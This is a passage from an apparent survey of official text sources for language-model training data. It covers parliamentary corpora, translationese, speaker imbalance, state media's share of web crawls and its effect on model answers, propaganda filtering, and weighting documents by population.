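Editing also changes the word frequencies that a language model learns. If members use a colloquial word and its formal equivalent equally often, but editors replace half of the colloquial uses with the formal word, the transcripts will contain the formal word three times as often as the colloquial one.

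The kind of meeting also affects the language. In the Knesset Corpus, about three quarters of the tokens come from committees, where most speech is spontaneous. The rest come from plenary sessions of the whole parliament, where members mostly give prepared, possibly edited speeches. Goldin and colleagues counted the different words in each 1,000-word passage and found that the vocabulary was more varied in plenary sessions, as one would expect of prepared speeches.

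Developers can't always get committee records. *German Parliamentary Corpus (GerParCor)* (2022) includes only plenary records because the German-speaking parliaments didn't all provide other types of document to the same extent. That made the corpus more even across parliaments but left out the committees, where the language might have been less formal.

Matching transcripts with recordings can narrow the data further. In their 2024 project, Ljubešić and colleagues ran speech-recognition software on the recordings and compared its output with the official transcripts. They discarded any sentence in which more than 10% of the characters differed. In Croatian, 74% of the recognised speech remained after matching and filtering. Most of the loss came from speech the parliament hadn't transcribed, followed by transcripts that differed from what members had said. The software's errors also contributed,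 so this kind of filter could remove more speech from people whose dialect the software handles poorly.

### Dialects in Norway and Denmark

Parliamentary speech doesn't have to be close to a national standard. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, but no spoken one, and people use their dialects even in official settings. Members of the Norwegian parliament come from all over the country and tend to speak as they do at home. Solberg and Ortiz used about 126 hours of parliamentary speech from 2017 and 2018.

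The official transcripts of these debates are not verbatim, so Solberg and Ortiz's team made new ones. Trained linguists and philologists corrected the output of speech-recognition software and wrote down dialect words as members said them, with their standard equivalents. They also worked with the parliament's stenographers to choose meetings with a lot of unscripted speech.

Solberg and Ortiz then tested whether the recordings helped a speech-recognition system. They trained a system on 300 hours of people reading aloud, then trained it further on the parliamentary recordings. The test used a separate collection of spontaneous speech from 12 dialect areas. The table gives the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript.

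| Dialect area | Read speech only | With parliamentary speech |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 39.0% | 31.3% |
| Rogaland-Hordaland | 50.2% | 41.6% |
| Sogn og Fjordane | 55.0% | 41.0% |
| Trøndelag | 55.8% | 41.4% |
| Average of all 12 areas | 48.4% | 37.3% |

Errors generally fell most for the dialects that the first system handled worst. They fell by about 26% in Trøndelag and 20% in Oslo, narrowing the gap between the two error rates from 16.8 to 10.1 percentage points. The exception was Rogaland-Hordaland, where the error rate was high but fell by only 17%. Some of the overall gain probably came from training on unscripted speech rather than on dialects, because the first system had been trained only on speech read aloud. That alone would not easily explain why errors fell more for most of the dialects it had handled worst.

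The Norwegian result depends on the recordings and the new transcripts. A developer who downloaded only the official text would get Bokmål and Nynorsk, with far less of the dialect. The balance between the two standards would still be realistic, because about 13% of the corpus is in Nynorsk, close to its share of use among Norwegians.

The Danish parliament is quite different. Its rules require members to use formal, respectful language and to address each other as "Mr." or "Ms." with a full name. Kirkedal and colleagues report that members' speech converges on Standard Danish, even though some may be native speakers of other languages or dialects. The researchers didn't measure this convergence or test their system on separate dialects, so the size of the difference from Norway is unknown.

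Their experiments show that parliamentary vocabulary can be a poor fit for other uses. A speech-recognition system combines a model of sounds with a language model that predicts which words are likely. When both were trained on parliamentary data, the system got 14.0% of words wrong in debates and 27.2% wrong in a test of people reading aloud. When the researchers replaced only the language model with one trained on transcripts of reading, the error rate on the reading test fell to 13.1%. That test contains unusually many names, numbers and spelled-out words, so the difference might be smaller for ordinary conversation.

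### Text that began in another language

Translated text differs from text originally written in the same language. Researchers call it translationese, a term that doesn't necessarily imply a bad translation. Some of its features come from the source language. For example, "he claimed they left the room" and "he claimed that they left the room" are both correct in English, but French requires an equivalent of "that", so a translator working from French may include "that" more often than an English writer would. Other features may come from the process of translating, such as a tendency to make the connections between sentences more explicit.

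These differences are often too small to notice in one sentence, but they accumulate. To detect them, Rabinovich and colleagues followed four steps.

1. Collect texts whose original language is known.
2. Divide them into passages of about 2,000 tokens.
3. Count linguistic features in each passage, such as how often it uses particular sequences of parts of speech.
4. Train a classifier on nine tenths of the passages to separate originals from translations, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every passage has been in the test.

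Grammatical features are especially useful here because a classifier that counted names might separate French speakers from British ones by topic rather than by signs of translation. Rabinovich and colleagues found that classifiers worked very well on parliamentary debates, literature, talks and political commentary. Methods that grouped passages without labelled examples also did well, although they had more difficulty with literature, perhaps because literary translators have more freedom.

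The first step is difficult with Europarl. Its labels for the original language are often missing and sometimes contradict each other, so Rabinovich and colleagues kept only sentences whose labels agreed across five versions of the corpus. Even a correct label doesn't guarantee natural text. Members edit the transcripts of their speeches before translation, and many choose to speak English although it is not their first language. Some translations also pass through a third language. A French speech may be translated into German from its English version, so the German text can pick up patterns from both French and English.

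Translations make up at least 95% of the text in 21-EuroParl, because each sentence has at most one original version and at least 20 translations. The proportion is even higher in languages that members rarely speak. If a third of the speeches were in English, for instance, only about 3% of the text in the average other language would be original. Jörg Leichtfried, an Austrian member, said one of the sentences in the corpus, about press freedom in Europe, in German. Like the machine-translated web pages described earlier, the Estonian version of his sentence adds Estonian text without adding anything from Estonian speakers.

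A bilingual parliament can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Rabinovich and colleagues used 6.6 million pairs of English and French sentences from the Canadian parliament, and 79% of the pairs were originally in English. A developer who uses the French half as a sample of Canadian French will therefore get mostly translations from English. The 79% figure doesn't mean that French speakers got too little time to speak, since French is the first language of only about a fifth of Canadians.

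United Nations translators also work mainly between English and the other five official languages. Much of the Arabic, Chinese and Russian text in the UN corpus was therefore probably translated from English. The corpus makers describe labels for each document's date, subject and place of processing, but none for its original language. A developer who wanted only text originally written in Arabic would have to identify it some other way.

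### Who speaks, and about what

A large amount of parliamentary speech can come from very few people. The Danish corpus has 1,857 hours from 434 speakers, an average of more than four hours each. An older Danish dataset of people reading aloud has 616 speakers in only about 390 hours. *Finnish Parliament ASR corpus* (Virkkunen, Rouhe et al., 2022) presents more than 3,000 hours of speech from only 449 speakers. Until voters elect new members, adding debates gives a model more examples of the same voices and opinions.

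These speakers also differ from the population in predictable ways. Men made up 71% of the 2,512 speakers in the Croatian, Czech, Polish and Serbian parliaments that *ParlaSpeech 3.0* covers. The median age was 50, and young speakers were rare. In the Knesset Corpus, men spoke about 81% of the sentences by members whose gender was known. Sentences by these members make up only about 62% of the corpus, since the database doesn't record the gender of officials, experts and other non-members.

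The shortage of women affects which subjects are discussed as well as who speaks. Goldin and colleagues found that words unusually common among women included "health", "violence", "welfare" and "shelter", while those unusually common among men included "tax", "bank" and "road". Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found a similar division across Europe, where women in most parliaments gave a larger share of their speeches to health, social welfare and education than men did. A corpus in which women speak less than men will probably contain less about these subjects than one in which they speak equally.

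Committee records seem to include many more speakers than plenary records. Goldin and colleagues counted an average of 9,534 speakers per half-yearly session in committee meetings, compared with 746 in plenary meetings. The plenary figure looks too high for a parliament with 120 members, so the method probably counts some people more than once, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

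What parliaments discuss depends on what governments do. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 34,800 speeches into 21 policy areas and a category for speeches about no policy. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators about as closely as the annotators' labels matched each other. The team then trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's labels and used it to label all 8 million speeches. Between 2017 and 2022, most parliaments gave a lot of attention to economic policy, the running of government, and health. Part of the attention to health may reflect the COVID-19 pandemic.

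Culture, foreign trade and public lands came up much less often. GPT-4o found only 145 examples about public lands, a category that includes national parks and forest fires, so the team had to search for more using keywords. Even the culture category mainly covers government policy, not how people cook or celebrate. A few speeches tell personal stories, but the comparison left them out, along with other speeches that had no clear policy topic.

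United Nations text has a narrow style. When Ziemski and colleagues chose sentences for testing translation systems, they excluded duplicates and reduced the number of short sentences so that the tests would not contain too many stock phrases. A developer who adds a lot of this text to a training set without similar precautions may train a model on those phrases repeatedly.

### States with weak archives

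Even a well-funded parliament can have records that are hard to use. Goldin and colleagues obtained Knesset documents going back to 1948, but the early ones were scans of paper. The text-recognition software had made so many mistakes that the researchers left these documents out of the processed corpus, which therefore starts in 1992 for plenary sessions and 1998 for committees. The later decades still supplied enough text, but excluding scans might leave almost nothing from a country whose records are mostly on paper.

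Digitising such records costs money. The British parliament paid to scan more than three million pages of Hansard, which made the 1.6-billion-word corpus possible. After scanning, someone still has to correct the text and identify the speakers. Yrjänäinen, Jonasson and Magnusson (2025), in *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees*, count parliamentary datasets among those well known to contain errors or to lack any guarantee of accuracy.

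States with less money for archives are therefore likely to be under-represented in official text, as they are on the web. The Israeli and British examples don't measure the size of that gap. ParlaMint can't either, because all 29 of its parliaments are in Europe. A developer who used ParlaMint to balance a worldwide corpus would add more text from the continent that already supplies most of the pages with a country-code domain.

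### National exams as tests

Governments and professional bodies also publish exams, which developers can use to test models. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), one of the regional tests mentioned in the previous section, contains 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages and 52 countries. The exams range from school history papers to medical licences and driving tests. About 60% of the questions were newly collected, and the rest came from existing datasets.

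Native speakers checked the new questions against the original documents. Because the exam writers had people in their own country in mind, the questions don't have the foreign subjects and unnatural wording of tests translated from English. They can test whether a model answers correctly about the traffic rules or medical guidelines that apply where its users live.

But a third of the questions need no local knowledge. The team sorted them into four types.

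| Type | Share of questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not regional | 34.4% | Mathematics, physics |
| Explicitly regional | 18.8% | Local laws, licensing rules |
| Cultural | 16.4% | A country's history |
| Implicitly regional | 30.4% | Business practices, world history |

The team labelled whole exams rather than individual questions. A question about Napoleon in a Greek history exam would count as cultural, even if the same question could appear in a French exam. The shares are therefore only a rough guide to how much local knowledge the test requires.

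Differences in difficulty also affect comparisons between the types. Mathematics needs no regional knowledge, but it was among the worst subjects for GPT-4o, a leading model when the test came out. A developer who compared only the totals could conclude that the model knew more about local life than about the rest of the world.

History allows a fairer comparison because some exams cover a country's own past and others cover world history. Among the languages with both kinds of exam, GPT-4o did better on world history in all but Telugu. This is reasonable evidence that the model had learned less about national history, though those exams may also test finer detail.

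The way researchers run a test can change the result too. When Romanou and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-4o's answers from 50 to 512 tokens, its average score rose by 3.1 percentage points. The gain was 17.2 points in Uzbek and 13.1 in Armenian. In the languages with the largest gains, the model had often explained its reasoning and reached the shorter limit before choosing an option. A developer using that limit could have mistaken cut-off answers for a lack of knowledge about Uzbekistan.

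Even a well-run exam tests only the knowledge that an authority has chosen to include, usually in an official language. Driving tests don't cover how people give directions, and multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model writes the way local people do. If a developer adds official text to the training data and then tests the model with exams, the score may rise simply because both contain formal language and official facts.

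## What happens when a source speaks for a government?

A developer who adds text from an under-represented country may mostly add its government's account of events. The risk is greatest with state media, the news outlets that a government owns, funds or controls. Their articles are usually free to read, and in a language with little other text online, a few of these outlets can supply a large part of a web corpus.

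### How much web text comes from state media

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* introduces WorldStateMedia, a dataset built to measure this. The researchers used a language model to suggest a web address for each outlet in State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media around the world. They checked the addresses by hand, which left 1,183 in 173 countries. They then extracted the matching pages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, rather than visiting the sites, because they wanted the text that language models train on. After dropping countries and languages with very few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Many articles appear in more than one crawl, so the number of distinct articles is 58 million.

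State media supply only about 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Their share of news would be larger, but the team didn't calculate it. In some smaller languages, state media supply a far larger share.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
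| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

These shares depend on how much other text exists in each language as well as on how much the outlets publish. Russia has more state-media pages in FineWeb-2 than any other country, but state media supply only 1.0% of the Russian text because there is so much Russian text from other sources. State media supply 0.2% of the Chinese text.

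State-media pages in a language can come from several governments, so a high share of them doesn't show which government is speaking. About 40% of the state-media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian don't come from controlled outlets. All of the pages from China's and Belarus's own state media do, so that 40% must come from other countries' broadcasters. A Uyghur corpus could therefore contain several governments' versions of events but little text by Uyghurs who work for none of them.

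### Controlled and independent outlets

State Media Monitor gives each outlet one of seven grades based on its funding, its ownership and governance, and who controls its editorial decisions. WorldStateMedia merges the three grades with the most state control into "controlled" and the other four into "independent". The BBC and France 24 count as independent, while China's Xinhua news agency and Qatar's Al Jazeera count as controlled. All of the South African pages in the dataset also count as controlled, although South Africa's media are very different from China's. The label describes a government's power over an outlet, not whether a particular article is true.

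An outlet's label can also change. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent body of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America article from 2014 counts as controlled. The choice of labels matters because the United States has more English state-media pages than any other country. Under the 2025 labels, 58.3% of those pages are controlled, whereas none would be under earlier labels.

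Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. With labels from 2022, it would have risen from 33% to 82%, so reclassifying outlets explains only a small part of the increase. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady, and again in late 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell several-fold. The team attributes the 2024 drop to publishers blocking crawlers.

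The 93% figure mainly reflects the near-disappearance of independent public broadcasters. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the shares shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. A developer who replaces an old crawl with a new one could lose most of the independent broadcasters' reporting without choosing to.

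### Russian and Ukrainian accounts of Crimea

WorldStateMedia also compared what state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine publish. It extracted self-contained statements from 269,001 articles and grouped them by topic.

The Russian outlets had 215,984 articles in English and the Ukrainian ones had 4,066. In English, the Russian outlets also covered subjects far from either country, such as the Libyan civil war, while the Ukrainian outlets mostly covered Ukraine. On most of the ten English topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements. One Russian statement was that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one was that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula".

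The two sides published much closer numbers of statements in their own languages, about 430,000 each. Ukrainian outlets supplied 68.1% of the statements about the Mejlis, a body that represents Crimean Tatars. A developer who used English state media to cover the dispute would therefore get almost entirely Russia's side, although both governments publish a great deal about it in their own languages. In a general English corpus, the imbalance would matter less because many other sources cover Crimea.

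### Searching state media for answers

State media can also affect a chatbot after training, if the chatbot retrieves documents to help it answer. WorldStateMedia tested this with 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The questions about Crimea, for example, were in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The four models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

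In one version, each question retrieved articles only from the country associated with its language, so a question in Russian retrieved Russian state media. In the other, it retrieved articles from every country that claims the territory. The team ran both versions with state media's English articles, which mainly address foreign readers, and with its articles in other languages, which mainly address people at home.

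The main measure of bias compared how often a model agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country controlling a territory and in the languages of the other claimants. When two of the models, Llama and Command-R, retrieved one country's English articles, the gap was more than 100%, so agreement was over twice as high on one side as on the other. Articles for domestic readers had a smaller effect. The English articles may be more one-sided, or the models may follow English text more readily, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

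Retrieving articles from every claimant made the answers more consistent across languages and reduced the gap, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Across all the tests, retrieving state media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 cases and raised it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. The researchers call this agreement factuality, but the measure is biased towards Wikipedia, which supplied both some of the retrieved articles and the answers counted as correct. The experiment is good evidence that retrieved state media can change a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the new answers are wrong.

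### State text on other websites

WorldStateMedia includes only pages from the outlets' own websites, so it misses copies elsewhere. In the first of its six studies, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the text itself in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a large multilingual web corpus. It compared these documents with two sets of articles that it calls state-coordinated: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from China's central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas and carries approved news.

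The team compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents using cosine similarity, which is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same ones in the same proportions. If each document has 100 different sequences and they share 20, the score is 20 / (√100 × √100) = 0.2. The team counted any pair that scored at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that cut-off. One judged that in 86% of them the documents had copied from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% had.

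About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, matched. Documents about football or the weather matched at a similar rate, but between 3% and 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions did. When the team searched for text from Chinese Wikipedia in the same way, it found a twelfth as many matches, although the two collections were of similar size.

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from known Chinese government or news sites, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article. Waight and colleagues think some matches arose because newspapers had to print the scripts, but that more probably arose because standard official phrases had spread across the Chinese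 web.

Blocking websites would therefore do little to remove this text. If a developer excluded every known government and news site, the proportion of matching documents would fall only from 1.64% to about 1.56%, because the filter would also remove much other text. The list of sites is probably incomplete, so a fuller one might remove somewhat more.

### Effects on a small model

Waight and colleagues then looked for signs of the same text in commercial models, whose training data they couldn't inspect. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced something very close to the rest. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often. The models were therefore probably trained on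 some state-coordinated text, but the test doesn't show how much, because the team chose phrases that many articles repeat.

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. It used continued pretraining on Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. The researchers trained separate versions on up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds:

- news articles that the government had scripted
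- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, on similar topics and from similar dates
- random Chinese web pages that didn't match the state-coordinated text

They then trained every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model trained only on the instructions. The version trained on just 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time.

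The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news described a socialist democracy. The two kinds of news were similar in language and subject, so the difference between their results suggests that the government's wording had an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general.

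The effect also extended to other languages. It was strongest in languages such as Japanese that share many written characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. So adding one government's text in one language can affect answers to people who never use that language.

### Commercial models and press freedom

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should describe China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. To test this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into one language so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

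The team repeated the comparison with language models as the judges. The gap was larger in more capable models.

| Model | Answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The fifth study found the same pattern with real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. It took 822 from people's conversations with ChatGPT and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. In a sample of the ChatGPT conversations, half of the political requests were for text such as school essays and work documents, so a slanted answer could spread beyond the conversation.

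The last study covered 37 countries, not including China. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language, so text in that language is more likely to reflect that country's media. The team asked GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in English and in the local language. The lower a country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. The pattern held with other measures of press freedom, and in most cases with Spanish or Chinese in place of English.

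All the models in these tests are now old, but Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memorisation study, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the 37-country study with the newest models available when the paper came out in 2026.

### Other explanations

People who write in Chinese may simply think better of China's government than people who write in English, and a model could learn that difference from ordinary opinions. National loyalty alone wouldn't explain why the difference was larger in countries with less press freedom, but those countries may also differ in wealth, culture and the amount of text online. If a government censors critical posts, the remaining text is more favourable even if officials wrote none of it. The 37-country study can't separate the effect of censorship from that of state media.

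Choices by a model's developer can also shift its answers. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. This difference is larger than most of the differences between the same model's Chinese and English answers, so state text on the web is only one possible source of a pro-government slant.

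One of the paper's reviewers considered the main finding unsurprising, since language models are known to reproduce biases in their training data. The researchers replied that the result wasn't certain in advance. Models share many parameters across languages, and later training pushes them towards a common set of values, so either could have removed the difference. The researchers see their contribution as measuring how large the influence is.

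The same reviewer's more serious objection to the continued-pretraining study was that it gave a fairly small model an almost uniform supply of propaganda, while commercial models learn from a vast mixture of sources. Waight and colleagues replied that two of their three sets of text weren't scripted and that the instruction training came afterwards, but they accepted that the experiment couldn't reproduce commercial training. They also point out that text used late in training tends to influence models more, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in a commercial model.

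Together, the six studies are strong evidence that state-coordinated text is in the training data and can change a model's answers. They don't show how much of the difference in commercial models this text explains.

### Vaccine schedules

An official source can also be the one a user needs. Waight and colleagues tested this with childhood vaccines, because the recommended age for a dose can differ between countries. They collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how old a child should be for each dose.

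All three models gave the American age more often than any other. Even where the local recommendation was different, they gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time. In those cases, GPT-4o gave the local age about 17% of the time when 98% of the language's speakers lived in the country, but only 8% when 60% did. The team takes this as evidence that health ministries can influence models in the same way as state media, especially where a language is spoken mostly in one country.

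The questions didn't name a country, which may also explain part of the pattern. If people in several countries speak a language, a model may give an age that is right for one of the other countries. Still, a parent who relied on these answers would often get American advice. A developer who excluded all government text to avoid propaganda could make that problem worse by removing the health ministry's own pages.

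### Which outlets AI systems cite

The outlets that an AI system cites are easier to observe than its training data. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares state-controlled outlets' share of AI citations with their share of visits to news sites in the same country. If state outlets receive 10% of visits and 20% of citations, the ratio is 2.

Answers to mostly English questions showed no preference for state-controlled outlets. Across 26 countries, the five systems (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Google AI Overviews and Grok) had median ratios between 0.50 and 0.99. The text describes all of these results as statistically insignificant, but the accompanying table gives a significant one for Copilot, which cited state-controlled outlets less than their traffic would predict.

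The result was different when people asked in their country's own language. In a separate dataset with 2,961 citations from 16 countries, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with similar traffic. The gap arose because commercial outlets received a much smaller share of citations than their traffic predicted (a ratio of 0.61), while state outlets received almost exactly the predicted share (1.01).

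Russia and China account for most of the effect, with 391 of the 426 citations to state outlets in the ten countries with the most data. In some of the other countries, the numbers are too small to be useful. Ukraine's ratio of 87, for example, is due to a single citation. When the analysis counted each country equally, the preference for state media was not statistically significant. Carragher therefore treats the findings about AI systems as hypotheses for later research. The findings are consistent with the results of Waight and colleagues, but a search engine's choice of pages could produce the same pattern regardless of the model's training data.

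### TildeOpen's propaganda filter

Bergmanis and colleagues kept Russian propaganda out of TildeOpen's training data because, they argue, Russia's state-controlled media fill the public web with falsehoods that then reach AI systems. The team began with lists of websites linked to propaganda and misinformation. Many of these sites are banned in the European Union by bodies including Latvia's media regulator.

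The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, as one would expect if Russian state text, like Chinese state text, spreads to other sites. The team therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics, using a program that finds topics from which words tend to occur together, and removed the topics with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

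One objection to filtering is that deciding what to remove is itself a political choice. A topic filter doesn't separate writers by their views, so it could remove an exiled journalist's report on the war, a Ukrainian's diary in Russian or a gay Russian's blog along with the propaganda. Russian state media already leave out people like these, so the filter could further narrow the range of Russian speakers the model learns from. Lists of banned websites also depend partly on the judgement of other governments. Bergmanis and colleagues describe this kind of topic filter only for Russian, although all of Hungary's and Serbia's state-media pages in WorldStateMedia come from controlled outlets too.

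Leaving the text unfiltered wouldn't make the data politically neutral. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify samples of mostly English documents from six open training datasets. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with those the trained models expressed. The study doesn't cover Russian propaganda, and a left–right scale is a poor measure of it. But the results suggest that a developer who removes nothing still passes on a political balance created by other people's publishing and filtering decisions.

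Removing known propaganda outlets is therefore easier to justify than removing whole topics. Anyone can check a list of outlets and dispute an entry, and the list leaves other writers' work on the same subjects in the corpus. But it misses copies on other sites. A topic filter can catch those copies, but the 5% figure doesn't show how many of the documents the filter removed were propaganda. Native speakers would have to read a sample to find out.

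## Can the limits of official sources be corrected?

Developers can correct some of the limits of official text by weighting documents, limiting how much any one institution supplies, and recording where each document comes from. These steps don't add the speech that parliaments and ministries leave out. To add it, developers need other sources, and tests that can show whether those sources helped.

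### Weighting documents by population

Survey researchers have a similar problem when too few people from some group answer their questions. A common remedy is post-stratification, which gives every answer from a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the data

This is 1 divided by the representation ratio. In the earlier three-country example, A, B and C had 50%, 30% and 20% of the speakers. Suppose the corpus in that example has 1,000 documents.

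| Country | Documents | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.625 | 500 |
| B | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| C | 50 | 4 | 200 |

The weighted totals match the speakers exactly. However, each document from C now counts as much as 6.4 documents from A, so anything odd about those 50 documents has a large effect. Statisticians express this cost as an effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

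(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 150 × 2² + 50 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 1,712.5 ≈ 584

If a researcher uses the weighted corpus to estimate how often speakers use a word, the estimate will be about as precise as one from 584 equally weighted documents. It will be less precise than that if many of the documents come from the same website.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size only slightly when the data already resemble the population. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, weighted a million computer-generated profiles of fictitious Koreans by sex, age and province. The weights ranged only from 0.87 to 1.24, and the effective sample size was still about 998,000.

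Their results also show that the choice of official statistics matters. Before weighting, the total variation distance between the profiles and South Korea's 2024 census was 0.0056 when the census figures covered only Korean nationals and 0.0142 when they included foreign residents. Song and Hong therefore ask dataset makers to state which population figures they used, the date of those figures, and who they include.

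Official population figures can also have gaps. Uruguay's 2023 census missed people in vulnerable groups most often, according to *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026). A developer who weighted text by those figures would underweight these groups.

Post-stratification works best when researchers know the size of every group and have enough data from each. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used it to estimate how many of Common Crawl's pages contain AI-generated text. Its sample had a different mix of pages from the crawl, but the researchers could correct for this because they knew how many pages of each kind the crawl contained.

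Groups shrink quickly as developers add characteristics. Ten countries, four types of source and two genders make 80 groups. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, warns that some groups may have too few records. An alternative, raking, adjusts the weights to match the total for each characteristic in turn, repeating until all the totals fit. It needs less information, but it doesn't guarantee that combinations such as "women in country C" have the right share. In the Korean data, raking reduced the distance from the latest population register from 0.018 to 0.007, while full post-stratification reduced it to zero.

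### Groups with no documents

If a fourth country, D, has 10% of the speakers but no documents, weighting can't correct for its absence, because its weight would be 0.10 divided by 0, which is undefined. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) makes a similar point about surveys, that any conclusion about people who had no chance of being in the data rests on belief, not evidence. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) reports the statistician Richard Valliant's advice to exclude such groups from the population under study. For a corpus, this means telling users that it doesn't cover D. Country labels don't solve the problem either, since even with them, *MAPLE*'s models did worse on news from a continent missing from their training data.

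The missing group may also be inside a country that the corpus appears to cover. Suppose all 50 documents from C are press releases from one ministry. Post-stratification makes the corpus match the distribution of speakers across countries, with a total variation distance of 0, but it also raises the ministry's share of the corpus from 5% to 20%. The corpus still contains no unofficial speech from C.

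Weighting by source type as well as country wouldn't help, because the dataset has no unofficial text from C to weight. Even if it had a few such documents, the developer would have to choose their target share, because a census can show how many people live in C but not how much of their language consists of speeches, complaints or jokes.

### Official text in a mix of sources

The best argument for official sources is that they can cover places and events that other sources neglect. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (de Brito, Madureira and colleagues, 2026) reviews 64 studies that used text to track the effects of floods, droughts and other hazards. Social media was a source in 45 of them, news in 13 and institutional reports in only nine. Social media over-represents young and urban people, while news and scientific papers concentrate on rich countries. The review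 cites a finding that a disaster in Africa must kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe to receive coverage in Western media.

In their review, de Brito and colleagues recommend including government reports and other under-represented sources to offset the dominance of the Global North. A district government may record a flood that no foreign newspaper covered. They recommend using such reports alongside several news outlets, Wikipedia and scientific papers, in more than one language, so that researchers can compare accounts. This advice is sensible, but they based it on their experience and did not compare datasets with and without government reports.

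Independent news, civil-society groups and community sources can each fill a different gap in official policy text. A ministry can describe a new clinic, a newspaper can report that it has no staff, a patients' association can explain who has stopped going, and a recording of a village meeting can preserve how people talk about it. Adding sources from more governments is a poor substitute. When *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* retrieved state media from every country that claimed a territory, the models' answers became more consistent but agreed less with Wikipedia.

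In *PashtoCorp*, Rahman (2026) tested what each kind of source adds to a 1.25-billion-word corpus of Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan. Digitised books and government reports made up only 0.6% of the documents but were the only source of 35% of the corpus's distinct words. Broadcasters' news made up more than a third of the documents but was the only source of less than 1% of the distinct words. Some of the words found only in the books and reports could be scanning errors, and the test didn't separate the reports from the books.

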